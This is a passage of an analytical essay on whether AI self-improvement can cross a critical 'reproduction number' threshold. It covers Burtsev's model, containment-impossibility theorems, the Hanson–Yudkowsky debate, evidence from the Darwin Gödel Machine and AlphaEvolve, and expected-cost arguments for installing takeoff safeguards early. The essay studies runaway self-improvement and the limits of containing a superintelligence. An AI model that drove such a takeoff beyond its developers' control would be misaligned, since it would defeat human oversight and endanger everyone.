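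The comparison with the Chicago reactor is useful for showing that growth changes smoothly around the threshold, but it can mislead about speed. At a reproduction number of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. That is under 20 minutes if a round takes one second, but more than five centuries if it takes half a year, as in Burtsev's reference case. Slightly exceeding 1 was dramatic in Chicago because neutrons are quick. An AI project would need either quick rounds or a reproduction number well above 1 to grow at a similar pace.

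The draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006), opens with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". Fermi understood his pile, but at least four things make it hard to understand AI as well.

### A small error can reverse the answer

In Burtsev's reference case, R peaks at about 0.352 times the recursive gain, a. The peak reaches the threshold of 1 only if a is at least 2.84, so a system with a gain of 3 crosses the threshold, while one with a gain of 2.8 never does.

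The other quantities matter as much. If a stays at 3 but the steepness of the S-curve for closure is 8 instead of 10, R peaks at 0.999. Measurement error matters too. R is gain times closure divided by hardening, so errors in the three can compound. If someone measures each to within 20 per cent at the peak, the true value of R could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.9, which covers everything from a quickly fading process to a strong takeoff. Fermi knew k to within a fraction of one per cent, which was the precision he needed.

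Still, distinguishing a system just above the threshold from one just below it may matter least, because the two behave much alike. By interpolation between Burtsev's scenarios, a rise in the gain from 2.84 to 3 brings AGI forward by only a few months. At a gain of 15, R is 3.75 from the start, so even a large error would leave it clear which side of the threshold the system is on. The more serious problem is that no direct measurement yet shows whether the gain is closer to 0.5 or to 15.

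### The crossing may be too slow to notice

Burtsev also gives a formula for how fast a small disturbance grows when R is close to 1. If v is the speed at which capability x is rising, the growth rate is approximately

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

With a = 3, R peaks at 1.057 near x = 0.195. Hardening, σ, is about 2.5 there, v is about 0.04 a year and the delay, τ, is half a year. The numerator is about 0.0057 and the denominator about 1.05, so the growth rate is about 0.005, or half a per cent a year. The system spends roughly five years above the threshold, and a disturbance grows by less than 3 per cent in that time.

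No benchmark could detect the disturbance's growth. In this model, a laboratory that expands its research effort by 10 per cent in a year speeds up its progress by 10 per cent, which is about 20 times the disturbance's growth. Even with a = 6, where R peaks at 2.1, a disturbance would take about five years to double.

Fermi's method of approaching from below doesn't carry over easily to AI either. A pile settles quickly after each new layer, so Fermi could measure the result before continuing. In principle, someone could give an AI project a known push, such as a single new technique, and measure how much further improvement follows. But near the same point in Burtsev's model, if R were 0.9, a disturbance would shrink by only about 1 per cent a year and take some 70 years to halve. The project would be very different long before the measurement settled.

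Burtsev draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics. He argues that people should measure gain and hardening directly in each development cycle, rather than look for the threshold in the slope of a benchmark chart. If each new increment of research ability does more than the last to produce the next one, that change might show up before any obvious acceleration. This seems right, but monitoring the approach to the threshold is weaker than knowing in advance where the threshold is.

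### The system changes its own constants

In a pile, k depends on the purity of the graphite, the amount of uranium and how the team arranges them. A chain reaction at about half a watt, as in Fermi's pile, leaves all of these practically unchanged. A self-improving AI system, by contrast, changes the quantities that determine R. If it finds a better way to do research, it raises a. If it automates the testing of new ideas, it raises χ and may shorten τ. A measurement taken before such a change no longer describes the current system.

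Burtsev's formula for the growth rate assumes that these quantities change slowly compared with the disturbance. His reference case fits that assumption poorly, because the system passes through the whole supercritical stretch in about five years, while a disturbance would take more than a century to double. The formula still indicates the direction of change, but it is not a reliable forecast for the following decades.

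How much this matters depends on how large each change is. Suppose a laboratory measures R at 0.5 and no development cycle ever raises it by more than 20 per cent. At the fastest, R would rise to 0.6, 0.72, 0.86 and then 1.04, so the laboratory would get at least three more readings below 1 before crossing. With half-year cycles, crossing would take at least two years, which would be a very useful warning. But the 20 per cent limit is an assumption about discoveries that nobody has made yet. A single new idea might raise R by more, and nobody could work out its effect in detail without already having most of the idea.

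Lenat's program AM shows the same difficulty on a small scale. It made discoveries early on but then stalled, and Lenat could explain why only afterwards. Extrapolating from the early discoveries would not have predicted the stall, and in another program the same kind of extrapolation might fail to predict that progress would speed up.

### Spare computing power moves the threshold

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that plentiful computing power could let a rather stupid system take off. If he is right, no fixed level of intelligence marks the threshold. A test showing that a system is safe below a certain level would hold only for the hardware used in the test. The result might no longer hold when the project moved to a larger machine, even if the code stayed the same.

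Burtsev's model shows one way this could happen. At today's capability, with a = 3 and χ = 0.5, R is 0.75. If many of the AI's good proposals go untested for lack of free computers, the laboratory could raise χ to 0.7 by buying more. R would then be 3 × 0.7/2, or 1.05, and the project would cross the threshold without the AI becoming any cleverer.

This would happen only where a shortage of computers was holding χ down. Burtsev also describes scenarios in which a lack of computing capacity holds back AGI however good the software gets. Someone predicting a takeoff would therefore need to know what limits a given project at a given time, and to revise the answer with each large purchase of computers.

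### What the impossibility results rule out

Some writers go further and treat the threshold as incalculable in the mathematical sense. The relevant theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, states that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

Suppose a checker could examine any program and tell whether it would ever take off. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P in isolation and, if P finishes, starts an AI system known to take off. This second program would take off if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

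*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies this construction to harm. The new program runs P and then harms people, so a perfect harm-checker would also solve Turing's problem. The paper concludes that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because it would require a procedure that nobody can write. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) presents a result closer to takeoff. In its formal model, no general procedure can decide whether a program's change to itself is an improvement.

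These results apply only to procedures that must give the right answer for every possible program, so they don't prevent someone from getting the right answer for one program. Programmers regularly prove that a particular piece of code will finish, despite Turing's theorem. A checker may also answer "don't know" for hard cases, and a cautious project could build only systems that the checker passes. Because computers are physical objects, no general procedure can predict the behaviour of every physical system either, yet Fermi predicted the behaviour of his pile.

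The theorems also apply only to programs with unlimited time and memory. Whether a particular system will take off within a year on a particular machine is a finite question, which simulation could settle in principle. Zhang and colleagues use a similar limit by having their self-improving program simulate its own operation for a bounded number of steps. In practice, a simulation detailed enough to answer the question would be a running copy of the system, with the same dangers. This is a real obstacle, but it comes from the computation and risk involved and has little to do with undecidability.

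An estimate may not need to be precise. The 1946 report showed that the air stays below any ignition point even on assumptions that exaggerate the danger, without locating that point. The same approach could work for some AI systems. Closure cannot exceed 1, so R cannot exceed a/σ. In Burtsev's reference case, the hardening σ is never less than 2, so any system with a gain a below 2 is subcritical whatever its closure. Such a bound should be easy to establish for a chess program that only tunes its own scoring. For an AI system that helps to write and test its own successor, it would require a trustworthy upper limit on the gain and a lower limit on the hardening, and nobody has found both yet.

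"Vingean" unpredictability, named after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, is another kind of limit. If you could predict exactly what a much cleverer agent would do, you would be at least as clever yourself. A weak chess player cannot foresee a champion's moves but can still predict who will win, so the principle permits confident forecasts about outcomes. It also applies only to agents cleverer than the forecaster. If the critical threshold lies below human intelligence, as Yudkowsky suspected, the system approaching it is still less clever than the people studying it. The principle therefore makes it hard to predict what happens after a takeoff, but is a much weaker reason to think the starting point is unpredictable.

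### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson doubted that a single project has such a threshold. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he described tools that people use to improve other tools, sometimes in a loop. When the loops are short and strong, a set of tools can improve very quickly, but Hanson observed that these "storms" of improvement usually run out. By his count, at most three in human history lasted long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better ones until it can take over most industries, and he asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had any chance.

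Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team was far ahead of others. In 1968, it showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson did not think a few more key ideas would have saved it, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which build up across a large community of makers and users. If AI is like this, one laboratory's improvements soon run into problems that only the wider world can solve.

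Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He stressed "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and cumulative advantage, meaning how much earlier wins help a competitor win later. He thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. In a later chapter, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", he argued that better tools did not change the team's brains, which did most of the work. An AI that improves itself would improve the part that does the inventing. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity, and that he saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

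In the terms used here, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about the size of a for one project. Yudkowsky has the better explanation of Engelbart. A mouse saves a researcher a little time in a small part of the work, so the recursive gain is small, and we can infer little from the failure of 1968 about a system that does the research itself. This shows why an AI might do better, but it does not show that one laboratory's AI could do without the thousands of small insights from elsewhere. Hanson's history of brief storms should make anyone wary of assuming that it could.

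Even if Hanson is right, the threshold still exists. Burtsev extends his model to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose there are two, and each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements in the laboratory that made it and 0.4 in the other. Each laboratory is subcritical on its own, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, because each improvement leads to a total of 1.1 more across the two. In one scenario, three individually subcritical laboratories share their results freely and get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three secretive laboratories whose leader starts exactly at the threshold. Burtsev chose all these numbers for illustration.

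The threshold would then apply to the research community as a whole, which makes it harder to calculate. A laboratory could measure its own gain, closure and hardening perfectly, find an R of 0.7 and conclude that it was safe. To calculate R for the whole community, it would also need to know how much its competitors gain from its work and how much it gains from theirs, and some competitors would keep their results secret.

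## What has been measured so far

Nobody has directly measured the reproduction number, R, of an AI project. Burtsev notes that research benchmarks such as RE-Bench and PaperBench test parts of the self-improvement loop by giving AI agents long engineering tasks or asking them to replicate published papers. These benchmarks do not measure how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of later AI development.

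The available evidence is less direct and comes from experiments with programs that rewrite themselves, economists' estimates of the returns to AI research, and figures that AI companies publish about their own work.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible for practical AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with trial and error.

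The system is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent can rewrite any of this code, but it cannot change the language model, the tests or the procedure that selects which versions to build on. Engelbart's team was in much the same position, because it could improve its tools but not its members' intelligence.

The researchers' software starts each round by choosing a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A version is more likely to be chosen if it has a high score, and less likely if it has many working offspring. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The software tests the new version on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code,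 and on up to 200 if it does well. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The first version had solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Many of the improvements were fairly ordinary. For example, the first version could only view or overwrite whole files, while later ones could view selected lines and replace a single string. Later versions also made several attempts at a task and used another model to choose the best.

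An agent that never got better at improving itself could still collect a series of useful changes, so a rising score alone does not show that gains compounded. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a comparison in which the original agent wrote every modification, however good its descendants had become. The comparison run reached 39 per cent, so about 19 of the self-modifying agent's 30 percentage points of improvement came without recursion, and recursion added the other 11. The comparison run also made its gains early and then slowed down, while the self-modifying agent set a new record after round 56.

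The gains from recursion depended on the archive, which people had designed. Keeping only the latest working version gave a score of just 23 per cent, because one bad change handicapped all the later ones. Keeping the archive but always choosing the best version as the parent gave 39.7 per cent, almost the same as with no recursion.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 11 points. The self-modifying run cost more than twice as much as the comparison run. With 200 tasks, chance can easily move a score by three or four points, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot. The o1 model could also see the hidden tests for the tasks the agent had failed, although the researchers inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of memorised answers.

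They also tried other language models in the finished agents. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced o3-mini, the model used in the Polyglot tests, the best Polyglot agent scored only slightly higher than the original (36.8 versus 35.6 per cent). Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models. The SWE-bench result supports this, but on Polyglot it looks more like the better model made the improvements unnecessary. If that is common, gains of this kind will not add up across generations of models.

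The experiment is good evidence that a program can get better at improving itself. About 51 per cent of the self-modifying agent's offspring could still edit code, compared with about 33 per cent when the original agent wrote the changes. But the researchers ran a fixed 80 rounds and leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that also work on the code around a language model. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure called "clade-level metaproductivity", where a clade is an agent and all its descendants. This measure should predict compounding better than an agent's own score does, since an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants.

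### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves other programs, not its own code. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that automatically scores each new version. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores and ranks the results, and the best correct programs go into a database that later proposals draw on.

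Google has used AlphaEvolve on the infrastructure it needs to build AI. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the system found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. It also sped up a calculation used to train Gemini models by an average of 23 per cent. AlphaEvolve itself runs on models such as Gemini, so an AI model helped speed up the training of its successors.

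This feedback is real but probably weak. If the calculation accounts for a tenth of training time, speeding it up by 23 per cent shortens training by about 2 per cent, and AlphaEvolve cannot make the same saving twice. The recovered computing power is also a one-off gain. The gains would compound only if each made later ones easier to find, and neither figure measures whether this happened.

People also have to step in when an automated search goes wrong. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers designed an environment and did a small run, then had to find out why results on fresh data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising. After that, they ran it again on a larger scale and fixed new computing bottlenecks. They think such systems are promising for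 safety research on problems that can be reduced to optimising one or a few numbers.

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. AI agents searched for faster code for graphics chips. When their progress stalled, as it sometimes did, the human team restarted it by switching between GPT and Claude models, changing the type of implementation and having agents debate one another. Without these interventions, the gains would presumably have stopped sooner.

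### An estimate of R

Economists can approach R from the historical record by comparing the progress of AI research with the effort that went into it. Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three factors, which has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, or how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort;
- how strongly better AI raises effective research effort;
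- how strongly greater algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability.

One calculation of the return to research uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The number of researchers and the amount of computing for experiments have each grown by roughly the same factor. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of these inputs gives a return of about 1.

This ratio corresponds to Forethought's r, so a value of 1 would put a fully automated laboratory at the threshold. But the historical growth in effort included many new computers. If the number of computers stayed fixed, as Forethought assumes, adding AI labour alone might achieve less.

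Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of efficiency on capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Past models gained about 7 ECI points for each tripling of training computation. The economists assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, which gives a factor of about 6.5.

They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be to meet the condition. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

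The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

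Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. Multiplying their three factors gives an R of about 0.56. This figure is rough, partly because the fourfold estimate comes from the system card (the technical report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

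The result also depends heavily on the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates for algorithmic efficiency that range from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training large models to tenfold a year for the whole process. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The table shows R recalculated with these figures, with everything else unchanged.

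| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | R if AI raises productivity 1.4-fold | R if twofold | R if fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

R exceeds 1 only when the fastest growth in efficiency coincides with the fourfold rise in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain for engineers would raise total research effort by less, because laboratories also need computers. In one study, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI quadruples the productivity of only that third, total research effort rises about 1.6-fold, and R falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

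R might be higher mainly because 9 per cent is an average over 16 points. Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The recent gain would then be about 19 per cent per point, and R would be about 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues cite ample evidence that the return has been rising, but they can't say how quickly. R was probably below 1 on average over this period, but it is much less certain that it still is.

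They also suggest estimating the missing factor from how much a laboratory spends on running AI researchers. If AI labour accounts for 10 per cent of research spending, a 1 per cent increase in effective AI labour should raise total research effort by about 0.1 per cent. Older data suggest that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to adding roughly 15 to 35 per cent more AI workers. Even at 35 per cent, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI workers to reach the threshold.

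No public data show how much laboratories spend in this way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The increase shows that OpenAI finds the agents much more useful than before, but it does not show how large the share is now.

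### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

More AI researchers may not help much if they all need the same computers for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing to estimate how easily one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

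The effect of adding researchers could depend heavily on how well they substitute for computers. Suppose researchers and computers initially contribute equally, and a laboratory then increases its researchers tenfold without adding computers. If the two are fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, research effort rises 4.3-fold. If they are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, it rises only 1.8-fold, and adding even more researchers could never raise it above twice the original level.

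Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If researchers can test a new idea on a small model, many of them can share the same computers. If they need something close to a full-scale training run, extra researchers spend most of their time waiting for computers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computers or both.

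A shortage of computers for training could also limit the benefit of better algorithms. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training had been 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some algorithms may therefore help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme version of this idea, in which capability eventually stops rising if training computation stays fixed, however good the algorithms become. They point out that researchers may have developed algorithms that depend on large training runs because they expected to have more computers each year. With fixed hardware, those researchers might have looked for different algorithms.

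Ord suggests that estimates based on efficiency might instead be too low. Greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more AI workers of the same ability on the same computers, which he calls a "labour explosion". Forethought's r describes this growth but leaves out research that makes each worker more intelligent, so Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

### What AI companies report

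Anthropic has published several figures about its own research, some of which Cunningham and colleagues summarise. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models released in 2025.

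In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. But its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, a level that is also a policy trigger (see "How AI developers set thresholds today").

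These two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude led 26 per cent of the work, measured by how long it used to take, and could now do that share instantly. If the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. A twofold acceleration would also require AI to speed up much of the work that people still lead. An eightfold rise in lines of code need not mean eight times as much progress either. Anthropic says reviewing AI-written code has become a new bottleneck. In Burtsev's model, this would limit closure, the share of each potential gain that reaches the next system.

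OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company has met its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published the same month, Ramez Naam argued that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. If he is right, this is evidence against a strong feedback loop so far, but weaker evidence against a slow one, because better tools and working methods can speed up research even when a model's score on a fixed set of tasks does not change.

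These company figures are all self-reported, and none measures R directly. Neither full automation nor faster progress would by itself show that R exceeds 1. Workers' estimates of their own productivity are especially uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that AI tools reduced the productivity of experienced open-source programmers.

### The sceptical reading

El Louadi argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that no AI system has shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. By his account, every experiment designed to test the idea has produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then a plateau. He adds that humans devised every major advance in AI architecture between 2023 and 2025, and that even in evolutionary experiments, people define the goal, the search space and the kinds of change allowed.

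The Darwin Gödel Machine, released six months earlier, does not fit the claim about one or two cycles, because it was still improving after dozens of rounds. The agents wrote the changes themselves, but El Louadi is right that people controlled the experiment. They chose the tests, kept the language model fixed and designed the archive that made the recursion useful.

He also argues that AI research shows diminishing returns. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence, because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so yearly gains must shrink as models approach that limit. Rising spending is ambiguous too. Companies might spend more because progress is getting harder, but Cunningham and colleagues expect they would also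 spend more if self-sustaining progress became possible, because investment would then bring high returns.

El Louadi also argues that AI performance has improved smoothly as computing power has grown, with no sudden acceleration. This is good evidence that no strong takeoff had begun by late 2025, but it cannot rule out an R slightly above 1, which would hardly show in the pace of progress.

The evidence from 2026 shows AI doing much more of the work of building AI, but El Louadi's central claim still seems correct. No system in these cases kept improving for long without people setting its goals, repairing its experiments or supervising its work. However, a laboratory could cross the critical threshold without that kind of autonomy, because R describes the whole laboratory, including its staff. The claim is therefore better evidence against an imminent takeoff by a seed AI working alone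 than against one in a laboratory where people and AI build each new model together.

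## The case for installing safeguards before they are needed

Nobody has shown that any AI laboratory has crossed the critical threshold, and nobody can say how close the nearest one is. Developers still have to decide whether to build a takeoff safeguard now or wait until the danger is clearer. One way to decide is to compare its cost with the loss they expect it to prevent.

### The expected-cost argument

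The comparison uses four quantities:

- c is the extra cost of installing the safeguard now instead of waiting.
- p is the chance that the system passes the threshold before anyone could add the safeguard later.
- e is the reduction in the chance of disaster if that happens. If disaster would follow in 50 per cent of cases without the safeguard and 49 per cent with it, e is 0.01.
- L is the loss that a disaster would cause, in the same units as c.

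Installing the safeguard now pays if

c < p·e·L

Suppose a programmer takes a few months to write and test a simple safeguard, at a cost of $50,000. The developer puts p at one in a million and e at only 1 per cent, because the safeguard would probably fail. A disaster would kill everyone, and the developer values each of the world's 8 billion people at $1 million, so L is $8 quadrillion (an 8 followed by 15 zeros). The expected benefit is then $80 million, or 1,600 times the cost. The table repeats the calculation with other invented values.

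| Case | p | e | L | p·e·L | Worth $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1 in a million | 1% | $8 quadrillion | $80 million | Yes |
| Smaller loss | 1 in a million | 1% | $1 billion | $10 | No |
| Weaker safeguard | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | $8 quadrillion | $8,000 | No |
| Smaller loss, likelier takeoff | 1% | 1% | $1 billion | $100,000 | Yes |

Dividing any one of p, e or L by a thousand divides the benefit by a thousand, so in that sense the three matter equally. But when p is tiny, the safeguard is worthwhile only if L is enormous. In the first case, L must be at least $5 trillion, which is far more than a bad industrial accident costs. The last row shows that a developer who sees a real prospect of takeoff can justify the safeguard without assuming human extinction.

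The weakest input is e, the chance that the safeguard works, because nobody has any data on it. Yudkowsky claimed only a "nonzero chance" of success for his makeshift safeguard, which could mean one in a million. That would be too low even in the first case, where e has to be above about six in a million to justify installing the safeguard.

Yudkowsky reasoned in a similar way, though he did not write out this formula. He compared an AI with power over billions of people to one that runs a city's traffic and on which a few million lives depend. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of the first should count as much as the certainty of the second. He did not think such arithmetic should settle everything, but he thought people should consider the stakes as well as the odds when choosing which scenarios to prepare for. He also pointed out that caution means different things in different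 jobs. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, he wanted safety designers to plan for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, even though a cautious forecaster would assume months or years.

The value of p depends on what people know at the time. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives the example of the atmosphere igniting, which was physically impossible but still counted as a risk in 1945 because people could not yet be sure. The same reasoning applies to Eurisko.

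### When waiting is reasonable

The case for acting early requires that the threshold is unknown, that the loss cannot be undone, and that adding the safeguard takes longer than the warning lasts. An unknown threshold is not enough by itself. People don't know when a light bulb will fail, but they wait until it does because they lose little and can replace it. A town that doesn't know in which year its river will flood can wait to stack its sandbags if the work takes one day and it will get three days' notice.

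Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argues that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error because they could not learn from the first error. They have to anticipate the danger and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it. Yudkowsky likewise asked designers to assume that they must make no unrecoverable errors in the first AI to pass the human level. He offered this as a cautious design assumption, without proving it. If people could simply switch off a runaway system, L would be much smaller.

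The second condition depends on the speed of the takeoff. A team that needs three months to add a safeguard could do it with three years' warning, but not with three weeks'. Developers can use that time only once they recognise that a takeoff is under way. In Burtsev's slow scenario, a system spends about five years above the threshold without visibly accelerating, so even a slow takeoff could leave them little notice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as the automation of half of machine learning researchers' work, because each advance may otherwise look too modest to convince everyone that something serious is happening.

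The deadline for installing a safeguard can also fall well before any disaster. Yudkowsky wanted the essential parts of a goal system in place while the AI "is still something that can be changed from the outside". After that, a team might be unable to add them even with plenty of time left.

Some preparation can wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon make the search far faster, extra effort now matters only until then. Early work makes more sense when a problem arrives before AI can help solve it, when an opportunity to deal with it closes early, or when the work takes years. By this test, a takeoff safeguard should be built early, because superintelligent help would not be available until the system it is meant to restrain was already far into its takeoff.

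### Three levels of preparation

A counter that halts self-improvement takes little work to build, but developing a goal system that remains friendly through a takeoff is a major research project and needs a much stronger justification. Yudkowsky therefore recommended three levels of preparation, depending on the project and the kind of work.

He distinguished the structure of a friendly goal system from its content. The structure lets an AI learn and correct its goals, and the content is what it learns, such as which actions would harm someone.

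He advised commercial projects with a serious chance of reaching superhuman AI to build the structure "one step in advance" of the AI's needs. The first step is to make the AI treat its goals as fallible. Before it can doubt the whole basis of its values, it should be able to trace them back to the people who supplied them and assess whether those people reasoned well. By the time it has any real general intelligence, it should understand the principles by which people choose between moral beliefs.

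For content, he advised the same projects to follow a "90/10" policy. If the complete content would take 1,000 days, the first 100 would provide 90 per cent of the benefit and the other 900 would provide 10 per cent, so a day of early work would be worth 81 times as much as a day of late work. By the expected-cost formula, the late work is worth doing only if p·L is at least 81 times as large as it must be to justify the early work.

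Projects that aim at superhuman AI, like Yudkowsky's own, should also do the safety work meant for later stages. He called their target "supersaturated" friendliness, meaning as much friendliness as the AI can usefully hold, added two or more stages before adding it becomes unavoidable.

Yudkowsky tied the level of friendliness a commercial system needs to its ability to improve itself, its present and expected intelligence, and the computing power devoted to it. More computing power and better self-improvement raise p by making a takeoff likelier, and greater intelligence raises L because the system could do more damage. Very wary software can also be more of a nuisance in some systems than in others. Yudkowsky did not expect a company to want its data-mining system to argue with the chief executive about layoffs because they might be unfriendly.

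Working one step ahead is safe only if the AI advances one step at a time, and a hard takeoff could cover several steps overnight. Yudkowsky admitted that a commercial project caught in a hard takeoff would have "a lot of work to do" before it was even nominally ready. He thought its programmers might need a long pause and might have to accept the social risks of taking one. The possible need for a pause is a good reason to put a brake in every system, including those whose makers have done the least other safety work.

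### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

With the values in the first row of the table, the safeguard would remain worthwhile even if p were one in 1.5 billion. Nobody can distinguish a probability that small from zero. A large enough L could justify precautions against almost anything, a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

At such odds, the safeguard may not even help. In the first row, it reduces the overall chance of disaster by one in 100 million. If it had a one in 10 million chance of causing a disaster itself, through a bug or misplaced trust, installing it would do more harm than good.

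Part of the reply is that the proposal applies only to systems that improve their own ability to improve, and that it imposes little burden. The calculation also counts only people alive now, so it does not depend on the disputed value of a vast future. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. With a constant 20 per cent risk of extinction each century, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries, compared with 99 at a risk of 1 per cent. Preventing one disaster therefore saves much less of the future if others are likely to follow. This lowers L for people who base it on future generations, but it barely changes the value of saving those already alive.

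A better reply is that the probability p may no longer be tiny. In laboratories where AI already does a substantial share of AI research, a takeoff is at least a serious possibility, so the argument can work with ordinary probabilities and smaller losses. The objection therefore applies mainly to Yudkowsky's demand that even "extremely primitive" programs have a safeguard.

### Safeguards that fail or mislead

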